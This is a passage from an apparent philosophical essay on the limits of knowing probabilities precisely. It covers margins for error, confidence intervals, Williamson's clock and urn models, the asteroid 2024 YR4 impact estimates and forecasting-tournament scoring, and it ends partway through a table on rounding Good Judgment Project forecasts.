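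In a footnote she gave the more general principle that a person with some attitude towards a claim has some disposition to have a similar attitude towards it in similar circumstances. So a person with a credence of 0.20 has some disposition to have a credence of 0.19 or 0.21 in nearly the same circumstances. Even if the evidence supports exactly 0.20 and could not easily have supported anything else, that person could easily have been off by a percentage point. They could still know that the figure is between 15 and 25 percent, as long as they had no real disposition to give a figure outside that range.

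The principle is less convincing for probabilities that people calculate. Someone who knows that a bag contains 99 red balls and 1 black ball is not noticeably inclined to say that the probability of drawing a red ball is 98 percent. The principle applies best to figures people reach by weighing considerations against each other.

Srinivasan also defended a stricter form of safety, which takes into account what people *nearly* believe. Her character Henrietta watches a full glass drain. Henrietta believes that the glass is at least half empty exactly when this is true, so she is never wrong. But belief requires 80 percent confidence, and just before the halfway point she is already 79 percent confident. Srinivasan thought that when the glass is exactly half empty, Henrietta does not know that it is at least half empty, because a moment earlier she nearly believed this when it was false.

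If this is right, one-sided claims about probability need a margin too, even when a person's beliefs are perfectly accurate. Someone might believe that a chance is at least 20 percent only when it is, but almost believe it at 19.9 percent. At exactly 20 percent, their belief would be true and they would have no false belief in any close possibility, but under the stricter condition they would not know that the chance is at least 20 percent.

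"Confidence" here means how far a person relies on a claim in deciding what to do, which is different from credence. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, illustrated the difference with Billy, who knows that a bag contains 99 red balls and one black one. For $1 he can buy a ticket that pays $1,000 if someone draws the black ball. Billy's credence that the ball will be red is 0.99, but he buys the ticket, so he is not relying on its being red, and his confidence that it will be red is close to zero. He relies instead on the probability of red being 99 percent, which he knows exactly because he knows how many balls of each colour there are.

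Goldstein and Waxman rejected Srinivasan's stricter condition, arguing that it fails in a wide range of cases. They defined a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that the person relies on it in nearby possibilities, and concluded that luminosity fails, assuming only that knowledge requires high confidence. The same assumption limits precision. Suppose an analyst's method could just as easily have produced 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 percent, and the analyst relies on whatever figure it produces. By Goldstein and Waxman's definition, the analyst's confidence that the risk is exactly 20 percent is 0.2, while their confidence that it is between 15 and 25 percent is 1, because all five figures fall in that range. The analyst can therefore know only the rougher claim, and this result does not depend on any version of safety.

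### Safety for credences

So far, the thing known has been a fact about a chance or about evidence. Moss holds that a credence can itself be knowledge, so she has to explain how a credence could be false in a close possibility. Her answer, which MacFarlane quotes, is that the content that Jones is 0.6 likely to smoke is true at a possible world if and only if that world is 0.6 likely to be one where Jones smokes.

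Moss considered a sceptical argument against this. In it, a fair coin has landed but nobody has looked at it, and someone has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads. However it landed, there is a close world in which it landed tails. That world is certainly not 0.5 likely to be one in which it landed heads, so the content that heads is 0.5 likely is false there, and the credence is unsafe.

Making the claim less precise would not help. If a tails world has no probability of being a heads world, then it is false in that world that heads is between 40 and 60 percent likely, or even more than 1 percent likely. The argument would rule out nearly all knowledge of probabilities, however imprecise.

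Moss replied that how likely something is can depend on how one describes it. Suppose a television presenter has nicknamed the winning lottery ticket, number 23433, "Winner". It is not at all unlikely that Winner won, but it may be very unlikely that ticket 23433 won, although they are the same ticket. The same applies to possible worlds. If one thinks of the close world as the one most like actuality except that the coin landed tails, it is not 0.5 likely to be a heads world. But it is 0.5 likely to be a heads world if one thinks of it as the one where somebody flipped the coin a bit harder. Whether a credence is safe therefore depends on how one thinks of the close worlds.

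MacFarlane thought this conceded too much to the sceptic. A person who buys a lottery ticket may vividly imagine winning, and may have bought it for that reason, but still knows that it will probably lose. Thinking about the possibility under a certain description does not remove this knowledge. MacFarlane suggested that Moss should stop applying safety to probabilistic contents and find another condition to rule out luck.

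In his own theory, he evaluates a probabilistic content relative to a world together with a state of information. Suppose the information supports a probability of 0.5 for heads. If we hold that information fixed while varying the world, the content that heads is 0.5 likely is true in every world. Believing it is then trivially safe, as believing a mathematical truth is. An exact credence would be as safe as a rough one, and safety would require no margin for error.

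Moss would still need to explain why some correct credences are lucky. *Mighty Knowledge*, an article on knowledge of what might be the case, prefers her approach to a rival theory partly because Gettier cases are counterexamples to the rival. She could naturally add the condition that the person could not easily have formed a different credence from the same information. Someone who gives heads exactly 0.5 because nothing favours either side would meet this condition. But a person who settles by feel on a credence of 0.20 in a catastrophe could easily have chosen another number, and so would not meet it, although they might know that the catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely.

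### Tossing a bent coin

Most chances have to be estimated from experience. Suppose that somebody bends a coin, so that symmetry no longer gives any guidance, and tosses it repeatedly to find out the chance of heads. The usual way to report the result is with a 95 percent confidence interval. If p is the chance of heads and E is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end, then the number of tosses needed is approximately

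n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

The figure 1.96 appears because 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If the chance of heads is about 20 percent, 62 tosses give an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points. An interval of plus or minus 5 points takes 246 tosses, and plus or minus 1 point takes 6,147. Making the interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many tosses, and no finite number of tosses reduces the interval to a single value.

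Williamson's margin for error surrounds the *true* value, whereas a confidence interval surrounds the sample result. The 5 points that come with 246 tosses are therefore a different kind of margin, although opinion pollsters use almost the same phrase for it. If the true chance is 20 percent and the coin lands heads 57 times in 246 tosses, the interval runs from about 18 to 28 percent. It contains the true chance but extends beyond the 15-to-25 band.

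The width of the interval also depends on the confidence level the experimenter chooses. From the same 246 tosses, an experimenter could report plus or minus 4.2 points at 90 percent confidence, or 6.6 points at 99 percent. Choosing a different level does not change how much the experimenter can know from the tosses.

The 95 percent measures how often the method succeeds. If many experimenters tossed the coin 246 times and each calculated an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true chance. A 5 percent failure rate does not settle whether failure is a close possibility. If every possible sequence of tosses counted as close, nobody could ever learn a chance by experiment, because any bent coin that can land heads could land heads 246 times in a row. Anyone who thinks people do learn chances this way must therefore treat some sequences as too abnormal to count as close,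 and it would be a coincidence if those were exactly the most abnormal 5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same and that one toss does not affect another. If the coin is made of soft metal and straightens a little each time it lands, the interval may be in the wrong place but will be no wider.

Even if we set all this aside and treat the 5 points as a margin for error, 246 tosses give us less knowledge than they seem to. With a margin of 5 points, a person could know that the chance lies between 15 and 25 percent only if it was exactly 20 percent. With a margin of 1 point, they could know this if the chance was anywhere from 16 to 24 percent. To be well placed to know a rough claim, a person needs a measurement considerably finer than the claim.

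### Knowledge from tosses

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) try to say which abnormal possibilities a person may leave out. They rank the possible answers to a question by how probable they are given the person's evidence. Starting with the most probable answers, they add answers to a set in order until the set's total probability reaches a threshold, t. The person may believe that the correct answer is in this set. If one of the most probable answers is correct, the person also knows that the set contains the correct answer.

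For example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold for belief, t, is 0.99. The first heads is most likely to come on the first toss, next most likely on the second, and so on. The probability of heads within six tosses is about 0.984, which is below t. Within seven it is about 0.992, so an observer may believe that heads will come by the seventh toss.

On this theory people can sometimes know a chance exactly. In one of Goodman and Salow's examples, a bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed coin. Someone draws one without looking, tosses it 100 times and gets heads every time. If it is the double-headed coin, they can know that it is, and so know that its chance of landing heads is exactly 100 percent. Goodman and Salow also say that one can learn how many sides of a die are red by rolling it enough times. If two sides are red, one can learn that the chance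 of rolling red is exactly one in three. This is possible because the nearest alternatives, one red side and three, give very different chances, and no alternative differs by only half a percentage point.

With the bent coin, the possible values can be arbitrarily close together, and each exact value has a probability of zero. Goodman and Salow rank the values in such cases by probability density, which is the height of the bell curve at each value. In their example, a scale compares the weights of an apple and an orange. If t is about 0.954, the user may believe that the true difference is within two standard deviations of the reading. If the reading is perfectly accurate, the user also knows that the difference is within that range. Goodman and Salow conclude that, at least in favourable circumstances, confidence intervals can correspond to what people know.

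We can apply their rule to the coin. An experimenter who had no earlier reason to favour some values over others tosses it 1,600 times and gets 320 heads. If the chance of heads is about 20 percent, the standard deviation for that many tosses is 1 percentage point. The experimenter may therefore believe that the chance is between 18 and 22 percent, and if it is exactly 20 percent, they know that it is in that range.

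Suppose that the chance is 20 percent but the coin lands heads 336 times, which is 21 percent of the flips. The experimenter may believe that the chance is between 19 and 23 percent. Goodman and Salow offer one definition of knowledge for followers of Stalnaker, who accept the KK principle, and another for followers of Williamson. Under the first definition, the experimenter knows that the chance is between 19 and 23 percent. Under the second, they know only that it is between about 18.5 and 23.5 percent, because this range widens as the sample frequency gets further from the true chance. Under both definitions, the experimenter knows that the chance is roughly 20 percent but not that it is exactly 20 percent.

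The threshold is a weak point because, much like the choice between a 95 and a 99 percent confidence level, it is not determined by the tosses. What a person knows also depends on the question. Goodman and Salow imagine ten people who each toss a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.95, and in the most favourable case, someone who asks how many tails there will be in total can know that there will be between 2 and 18. Someone who asks how long it will be before everyone has finished can know only that there will be between 1 and 70 tails. Goodman and Salow left open how context settles which question is relevant. Their theory explains how rough knowledge of a chance is possible, but it does not give a unique width for the range in which the experimenter knows the chance lies.

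It also allows someone to change their mind without having made a mistake. If an observer believes that heads will come by the seventh toss, and the first toss lands tails, they should give up that belief and believe instead that heads will come by the eighth. The tail was compatible with what they believed before.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers revised a much more prominent probability in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and further observations showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the probability passed 1 percent in late January and reached 3.1 percent on 18 February. It fell to 1.5 percent the next day, 0.28 percent the day after, and 0.004 percent by 24 February. The European Space Agency (ESA) made its own estimate, which peaked at 2.8 percent and had fallen to 0.001 percent by 25 February.

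The agencies were publishing evidential probabilities. They worked out which orbits fitted the observations, allowing for measurement error, and how much of the probability belonged to orbits that led to an impact. The figures were not estimates of a chance that kept changing. Gravity had almost entirely determined where the asteroid would be in 2032, so the chance of an impact was presumably close to zero the whole time.

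A simplified calculation shows why such a figure can rise steadily and then collapse. The Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to cross the Earth's neighbourhood at any point along a line 1,275,000 kilometres long, and the Earth covers part of that line. The probability of an impact is then 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3 percent, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If the next observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability falls to zero.

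At each stage the earlier figure was correct on the evidence available. Before the first of these revisions, there was a one-in-three probability that the Earth would remain on the shorter line, so the average of the possible new figures was (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 0) = 1 percent. When the probability was 3 percent, anyone who knew that further observations would settle whether the asteroid would hit should have been 97 percent sure that the figure would drop to zero. The February 2025 estimates therefore made that month's collapse likely.

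The estimated probability of a lunar impact followed the same pattern. As the risk to Earth fell away, NASA gave a 1.7 percent probability that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon instead. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope raised this to 3.8 percent and then, by June 2025, to 4.3 percent. Further Webb observations in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact.

These revisions again raise MacFarlane's difficulty about the tossed coin for the view that a credence can itself be knowledge. On that view, an astronomer who was certain in March 2025 that the asteroid would miss would have to deny that anyone had known in February that an impact was 3 percent likely. The ordinary view does not have this difficulty, because on it the February claim was about the February evidence and remained true in March.

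A revision made without new evidence would have counted against the February figure. If NASA had found a programming error and recalculated from the same observations, 3.1 percent would never have been what the evidence supported. Repeated corrections of that sort would show that the agency could easily have been wrong, and by roughly how much. The difference between NASA's and ESA's estimates is more informative here than the fall to zero. On 18 February NASA gave 3.1 percent and ESA gave 2.8 percent, using largely the same observations but separate calculations. They can be compared this way because both agencies have a tested model of asteroid motion and telescope error, and nobody has a comparable model for AI catastrophe. The gap of 0.3 points is a reason to doubt that anyone knew the evidential probability to be exactly 3.1 percent, but both figures are well within the range for a claim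 that it was between 2 and 4 percent.

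## A glimpsed urn and an unmarked clock: not knowing how likely something is on one's own evidence

NASA and ESA could check their figures for 2024 YR4 because most of their evidence was a list of recorded observations, which anybody could reread. People often judge probabilities from evidence they can't reread, such as a glimpse or a half-remembered conversation. They may then be unsure what their evidence is, and therefore how probable it makes a claim. The models in *Very Improbable Knowing* can be used to calculate the size of this uncertainty, which can be a couple of percentage points or more than fifty.

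### States, evidence and a prior

Williamson's models consist of states, which are ways things might be. As with the heights of the tree, a person leaves open every state consistent with what they know, and knows whatever is true in all of those states. Each state also has a prior weight, and Williamson usually made the weights equal so that nobody could suspect him of choosing them to get his results.

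The evidential probability of a claim is the share of open states in which it is true, so it can vary from state to state. One can therefore ask whether a person knows that the evidential probability of rain is 20 percent, just as one can ask whether they know that it will rain.

In Williamson's smallest example, there are three states in a row, x, y and z, and a person cannot rule out their own state or any state next to it. Someone in x can rule out z, so they know they are not in z, and the evidential probability of that claim is 100 percent. Someone in y cannot rule out any of the three states, so the probability is about 67 percent. Someone in x cannot rule out being in y, so they do not know whether the probability is 100 percent or 67 percent.

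The people in these models reason perfectly and know how the model works, including the prior. Real people don't, but this idealization makes the results stronger. As Williamson put it, "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". If a perfect reasoner cannot tell how probable a claim is, someone who reasons badly will not do better.

### An urn seen at a glance

Williamson's definitions apply directly to the following example, though it is not his. An urn holds 100 balls, some red and the rest black, and somebody is about to draw one at random. An onlooker glimpses the balls and can judge the number of red ones with a margin for error of 2. Each state specifies how many balls are red and which ball will be drawn, and all states have the same weight.

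If there are 20 red balls, the onlooker knows only that there are between 18 and 22. That leaves five possible numbers with 100 possible draws each, or 500 open states. The ball drawn is red in 18 + 19 + 20 + 21 + 22 = 100 of them, so the evidential probability of drawing red is 100/500, or 20 percent. By the same calculation, it is 18 percent if there are 18 red balls, 19 percent if there are 19, and so on. This pattern breaks only at the ends of the scale. If there are no red balls, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are open, and the evidential probability is 1 percent although the chance is zero.

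With 20 red balls, then, the onlooker cannot rule out that the evidential probability is 18, 19, 21 or 22 percent. All these figures lie between 15 and 25, so the onlooker knows that the probability is roughly 20 percent. It is in fact exactly 20 percent, but the onlooker doesn't know that.

They also know that they know the rough claim, because the band at this second level, 16 to 24 percent, still fits within the claim's range. At the third level the band widens to 14 to 26 percent and no longer fits.

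Now suppose there are 24 red balls. The evidential probability is 24 percent, so the claim that it is roughly 20 percent is still true. But for all the onlooker knows, there are 26 red balls, which would make the probability 26 percent and the rough claim false. So the onlooker does not know the rough claim. They can know it only if there are between 17 and 23 red balls.

### The hand of a clock

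Williamson's own example is a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand, which can point to any of a large number of equally spaced positions. Someone looking at it from a distance can tell roughly where the hand is pointing, but cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. Each position is one state. For all the viewer knows, the hand could be at any position within their margin for error of the real one.

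Suppose there are 60 positions, numbered clockwise from 0 to 59, and the margin is 2. The claim is that the hand is at position 10 or beyond, meaning somewhere from 10 to 39. Its evidential probability rises quickly as the hand approaches 10 and passes it:

| Position of the hand | Positions left open | Number of these at 10 or beyond | Evidential probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4–8 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
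| 7 | 5–9 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 8 | 6–10 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 9 | 7–11 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 8–12 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 11 | 9–13 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 12 | 10–14 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

If the hand is at 8, the evidential probability is 20 percent, as it was for the urn with 20 red balls. But the viewer cannot rule out any position from 6 to 10, so for all they know the probability is 0, 20, 40 or 60 percent. They do not even know that it is roughly 20 percent. They know only that it is no higher than 60 percent, and they do not know that they know this, because for all they know the hand is at 10, and there they could not rule out position 12, where the probability is 100 percent.

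Averaging does not give the viewer the evidential probability either. The five open positions are equally likely, so the expected value of the evidential probability is (0 + 0 + 20 + 40 + 60)/5 = 24 percent. With 20 red balls in the urn, the corresponding average is (18 + 19 + 20 + 21 + 22)/5 = 20 percent, which is correct.

### How fast the probability changes

The onlooker at the urn and the viewer of the clock both have a margin of 2 and an evidential probability of 20 percent, but a small change in the evidence can alter the probability much more for the clock. One more red ball adds 1 percentage point, so an error of 2 balls shifts the probability by 2 points. When the clock's hand is near 10, moving it by one position adds 20 points, so an error of 2 positions can shift the probability by 40 points.

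At the other extreme, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight while the viewer looks at the clock. The evidential probability of heads is 50 percent wherever the hand is, so the viewer can know it exactly without knowing the hand's position. Mahtani's objection to margins for error is based on this kind of case.

How well a viewer knows a probability depends on the claim, even when the clock and the viewer's eyesight stay the same. If the hand is at 8, the viewer's evidence leaves positions 6 to 10 open. Three of those five are even, so the probability that the hand is at an even-numbered position is 60 percent. If the hand is at 9, positions 7 to 11 are open and only two are even, so the probability is 40 percent. It alternates between these two values all the way round the dial, so the viewer always knows that it is between 40 and 60 percent.

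If the same dial has finer divisions, so that the viewer's margin is 12 positions instead of 2, the probability that the hand is at an even position is always 12 or 13 out of 25. The viewer therefore knows that this probability is between 48 and 52 percent. But finer divisions do not narrow the range for the claim that the hand has reached a certain point. If the evidential probability of that claim is 20 percent, 5 of the 25 open positions are at or past the point. That number would be 17 if the hand were 12 positions further on and 0 if it were 12 positions further back, so for all the viewer knows, the probability could now be anywhere from 0 to 68 percent.

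Sharper eyesight doesn't solve the problem either. With the original positions and a margin of 1, the viewer would leave open only three positions, and the probability that the hand was at 10 or beyond would jump from 0 to 33 to 67 to 100 percent with each step of the hand. The viewer would be in doubt at fewer positions, but at those positions they would still struggle to say how much doubt was right.

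So how closely a person can know a probability depends on how much it varies across bodies of evidence that the person cannot tell apart. A witness who dimly remembers a shot at about ten o'clock may be able to say very little about how probable it is, on that memory, that the shot came before ten. The same witness may have quite precise but useless knowledge of how probable it is that the shot came in an even-numbered minute.

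### Knowing what one probably doesn't know

When the hand is at 8, the viewer knows that it is between 6 and 10. At any other position they would not know this, because they could not rule out every position outside that range; at 9, for example, they could not rule out 11. So they know that the hand is between 6 and 10 in only one of the five open states, and the evidential probability that they know it is 20 percent.

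On a finer dial, the probability is even lower. If the margin is h positions, the probability that the viewer knows the strongest thing they do know about the hand is 1/(2h + 1), which is less than 1 percent for a margin of 50 positions. Williamson called this improbable knowing. The viewer can even know that they are unlikely to have this knowledge, because it is improbable at every position on the dial.

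One might object that someone does not know something if their evidence makes it nearly certain that they do not know it. Williamson answered that a stricter standard for knowledge would not remove the problem. Under a stricter standard the viewer knows less, so the margin is wider, h is larger, and the probability of knowing is smaller. The only way to avoid this is to say that the viewer learns nothing by looking at the clock.

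It also makes little difference if the viewer is unsure how wide the margin is. Let q be the evidential probability that the margin has its actual width, and suppose that it is equally likely to be wider or narrower. If it is wider, the viewer does not know the claim. If it is narrower, they know it with a probability of at most 1. If it has its actual width, the calculation for a fixed margin applies, and the probability is below a half. The total is therefore at most

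(1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2.

So even then, Williamson concluded, the viewer knows something that on their own evidence they are no more likely than not to know.

This happens with the strongest claims a person knows, and weaker claims are safer. If there are 20 red balls in the urn, the onlooker knows that the probability of red is roughly 20 percent, and would also know it in each of the other open states, so the evidential probability that they know it is 100 percent. If there are 23 red balls, they still know the rough claim, but they would not know it if there were 24 or 25, so the evidential probability that they know it is 60 percent.

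Williamson used improbable knowing to explain a puzzle about long lists of facts. Someone carefully checks 500 historical claims, knows each of them, and deduces that all 500 are true. Deduction should extend knowledge, so they should know that the whole list is correct, but we are reluctant to say they do because even careful checkers make some mistakes. Suppose that, on their evidence, the probability that they know any given claim is 99 percent, independently of the others. The probability that they know all 500 is then 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. On Williamson's account, they may still know that the whole list is correct, and we are reluctant to say so because we expect people who know something to be able to tell that they do.

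Acting on such knowledge is awkward. Williamson imagined a case in which it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if he knows a certain fact. Hamlet does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. So it is rational for him to act, even though his evidence makes it almost certain that acting is not rational. If he holds back, Williamson said, he has a good excuse but not a justification. Many people will find this hard to accept as advice. Williamson replied that nobody should expect a theory of knowledge to guarantee that rational people avoid such predicaments.

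### Failures of reflection

It seems that someone who learns that a claim's evidential probability is c should give the claim probability c. More exactly, the claim's probability, given that its evidential probability is c, should be c. This reflection principle resembles Lewis's Principal Principle, with evidential probability in place of chance.

It fails for the clock. Suppose the hand is at 8. Of the open positions, only 8 gives "10 or beyond" an evidential probability of 20 percent, and at 8 the claim is false. So the probability of the claim, given that its evidential probability is 20 percent, is zero. Given that its evidential probability is 60 percent, the hand must be at 10, so the claim is certain. If an oracle truthfully told the viewer, "Your evidence made this claim 20 percent likely," the viewer could work out that the claim was false.

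Learning the number can therefore change it. Before hearing from the oracle, the viewer should be 20 percent confident that the hand has reached 10. When the oracle tells them that 20 percent was the correct level of confidence, they learn something about the hand, so 20 percent is no longer correct.

In the urn example, reflection holds for drawing a red ball, except near the ends of the scale. If the evidential probability of red is 22 percent, there must be 22 red balls, so the probability of drawing one is 22 percent. But reflection fails for claims about how many red balls there are. If there are 20, the evidential probability that there are at least 20 is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. That figure arises only when there are exactly 20, so given that the figure is 60 percent, it is certain that there are at least 20.

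Williamson proved when such failures arise. His result covers models with finitely many states, where each state has some prior weight and a person's evidence never rules out the state they are in. In these models, reflection holds for every claim if and only if the states divide into separate groups, so that a person in any state leaves open exactly the states in that group. Everyone in a group then has the same evidence, so the evidential probability of any claim is the same throughout the group and a person can know it exactly.

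The KK principle, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, is not enough to guarantee that people know how likely something is on their own evidence. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson contrasts a good case, in which someone sees blood on a knife, with a bad case, in which a demon causes an identical experience and there is no bloodied knife. In the good case the person knows that there is blood on the knife. In the bad case they don't know that there isn't, because for all they know they are in the good case. If these are the only two states and have equal weight, the evidential probability of blood is 100 percent in the good case and 50 percent in the bad one. The KK principle holds in this model, but someone in the bad case does not know that the probability is 50 percent. The evidential probability is 50 percent only in the bad case, so given that it is 50 percent,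 the probability of blood is zero.

### Conditions on probability that are not luminous

In the clock model, having an evidential probability of exactly 20 percent is not a luminous condition, since it holds at position 8 and the viewer there cannot know that it does. One might hope that a less exact condition, such as having an evidential probability above 50 percent, would be luminous.

The claim that the hand is at 10 or beyond has a probability above 50 percent from position 10 onwards. When the hand is at 11, the probability is 80 percent, but the viewer cannot rule out position 9, where it would be 40 percent. So they do not know that the claim is more likely than not. They first know this at 12, where they can rule out every position except 10 to 14 and therefore also know that the claim is true. However finely we divide the dial, the viewer never knows that a claim of this kind is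 more likely than not without also knowing that it is true.

Williamson had argued more generally against luminous probabilities in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008). Operational epistemology, in his sense, looks for rules for thinking where people can always know whether they are following them. He had already argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that the only such rules are trivial. The 2008 paper extends the argument to probabilities, including probabilities of probabilities and expectations of expectations, to show that the problem doesn't arise only from the everyday concept of knowledge.

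"Make your credence equal to the probability on your evidence" is the obvious example of a rule that fails the test. A viewer with a credence of 0.20 when the hand is at 8 follows it perfectly. If the hand had been at 9, the same credence would have been 20 points too low, and the viewer cannot tell which position the hand is in. Asking what an ideally rational person would think doesn't help either. Eder reports in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences* that Williamson denied that evidential probabilities are the credences of such a person. Even if he was wrong, the viewer would still have to say what evidence the ideal person would have.

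Williamson identifies a person's total evidence with everything they know. People often cannot tell whether they know something, so they often cannot tell what their evidence is. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra, for example, wrongly thinks that their evidence includes having seen a zebra. Williamson took seriously the objection that evidence nobody can identify is useless as a guide, but he argued that other theories face the same difficulty. Even if evidence consisted only of what people find by introspection, they would often struggle to say what they had found.

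### Can people know what their evidence is?

Critics of the clock model need not go that far. In a model with a fixed margin, the viewer knows exactly how wide their margin is, which Williamson himself called "obviously a gross idealization". Dutant and Rosenkranz thought such models make it too hard for people to know about the limits of their own knowledge, so they distrusted what the models imply about knowing that one knows. Their complaint matters here because judging how likely something is on one's evidence is partly judging what one knows.

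We can therefore repeat the two calculations with the other rules for open possibilities that philosophers have proposed for trees and clocks. Suppose that there are 20 red balls and it looks as if there are 20, and that the hand is at 8 and looks as if it is at 8. The margin is still 2, and the person knows exactly how things look. The evidential probabilities that they cannot rule out are then:

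| Rule for what is open | Drawing red | Hand at 10 or beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 18–22% | 0–60% |
| Margin that grows on both sides | 20% | 20–33% |
| Margin that grows only on the side of the error | 19–21% | 14–43% |
| Margin around the estimate | 20% | 20% |

These results are less pessimistic than those for a fixed margin. When the margin grows on both sides, the open numbers of red balls are always centred on 20, because that is how many there seem to be. Their average is always 20, so the onlooker knows that the evidential probability of red is exactly 20 percent. The onlooker still doesn't know the chance of red, which may be anything from 18 to 22 percent.

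The problem is harder to remove in the clock case. If the margin grows on both sides and the hand is really at 10 but looks as if it is at 8, the viewer leaves open every position from 4 to 12. Three of those nine positions are at 10 or beyond, which gives a probability of 33 percent. So the viewer cannot rule out a probability well above 25 percent, and still does not know that it is roughly 20 percent. The viewer can know this only if the margin is placed around the estimate, and that rule assumes that the viewer can never be wrong by more than 2 positions.

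All the rules except the fixed margin also rely on the person knowing exactly how things look. This is reasonable for some instruments, such as a digital scale. Weatherson assumed that the user of one knows what it reads, knows that they know, and so on, except when the display flickers between 832 and 833 grams. He thought the assumption rather implausible for an analogue scale, where the user has to judge by eye where the pointer sits between two marks. Williamson said he found it at least as hard to tell what time a clock appears to show as to tell what time it does show. Someone who cannot tell whether the hand looks as if it is at 8 or at 9 will again be unsure whether the probability is nearer 20 or 40 percent.

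Evidence would also be easier to identify if it consisted only of appearances. If people always knew those, they would always know their evidence, and reflection would hold. But the probabilities would then depend more heavily on the prior. In Williamson's model, any real position of the hand is compatible with any apparent one. If every combination had the same prior weight, the hand's appearing to be at 8 would be no guide to where it was. The prior must therefore treat small errors as more likely than large ones, and the probability of a claim about the hand's position depends on how much more likely. If the prior gives a probability of 20 percent to the hand's being at least 2 positions further on than it looks, the claim that it has reached 10 is 20 percent likely, but with a prior that gives 15 percent, the claim is only 15 percent likely. Even someone who knew their evidence perfectly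 would have to know which prior was right to know how likely the claim was.

In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies defended the view that people are always in a position to know what their evidence is. He distinguished two meanings of "in a position to know". Suppose someone sees a shade of red that they cannot reliably tell from its nearest neighbours. Their experience may still represent precisely that shade, and so justify them in believing that it does. They are then in an *epistemic* position to know which shade they are experiencing, because they have all the support they need. They are not in a *doxastic* position to know it, because they could easily have formed the same belief about a neighbouring shade. Smithies argued that poor discrimination limits only what people are in a doxastic position to know, so Williamson's argument does not show that people can fail to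 be in an epistemic position to know their evidence.

If Smithies is right, a person's evidence might support exactly 20 percent, and the person might have everything they need to know this except the ability to tell their evidence from slightly different evidence. That would preserve the idea that evidence is transparent, but the person still couldn't state the figure and know it was right. Smithies allowed that Williamson's argument may succeed for doxastic positions, and he extended it from knowledge to justified belief. If it does succeed, the person couldn't claim even a justified belief in the exact figure.

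De Rizzo was more optimistic about people's knowledge of their own beliefs. He suggested that people's confidence that they *believe* something may closely follow their confidence in the thing itself, and he saw some support for this in experiments on how well people monitor their own perceptual judgments. If so, the viewer of the clock may know that they are about 20 percent confident that the hand has reached 10, even if they don't know whether their evidence supports that much confidence.

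Williamson gave another reason, unrelated to blurred vision, for doubting that people know what their evidence is. To know how probable a claim is on all their evidence, a person must know what the evidence leaves out as well as what it includes. He described an animal that searches its memory for a fact and gives up after five minutes if nothing comes. Until then, the animal cannot tell whether it lacks the fact or is just slow to recall it. A person who has only glimpsed an urn has little to search through, but someone whose judgment rests on years of reading may take a long time to find out what they know.

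## Forecasting tournaments and how fine a probability judgment can be

People who can't list all their evidence can still test their judgment by making many forecasts and comparing them with what happens. Forecasting tournaments do this on a large scale. Entrants give probabilities for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know the outcomes.

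### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. A forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome scores minus infinity, the worst possible score.

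Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe to be true. But small errors cost very little, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

When p is 20 percent, even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.16. Saying 25 percent instead adds only 0.0025.

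A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who assigns each cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will. Someone who assigns 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the others is worse calibrated, because one in five of the "10 percent" candidates succeeds. Yet the second set of forecasts is more useful, and its average Brier score is 0.0085 instead of 0.0099 (lower is better).

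The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution, the ability to separate events that happen at different rates. Rounding forecasts to a coarser scale loses some resolution, but this matters only if the finer distinctions reflected real differences in probability.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to test how fine a probability judgment can be. The project took part in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. The study covered 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. A forecast of 20 percent became 21.4 percent with seven bins,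 16.7 percent with three, and 25 percent with two.

They chose these numbers to match the ways in which intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins correspond to phrases such as "very unlikely", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to statements that begin "we judge that". For each question, they worked out how much rounding raised a group's average Brier score. The mean increases were as follows, with medians in brackets:

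| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
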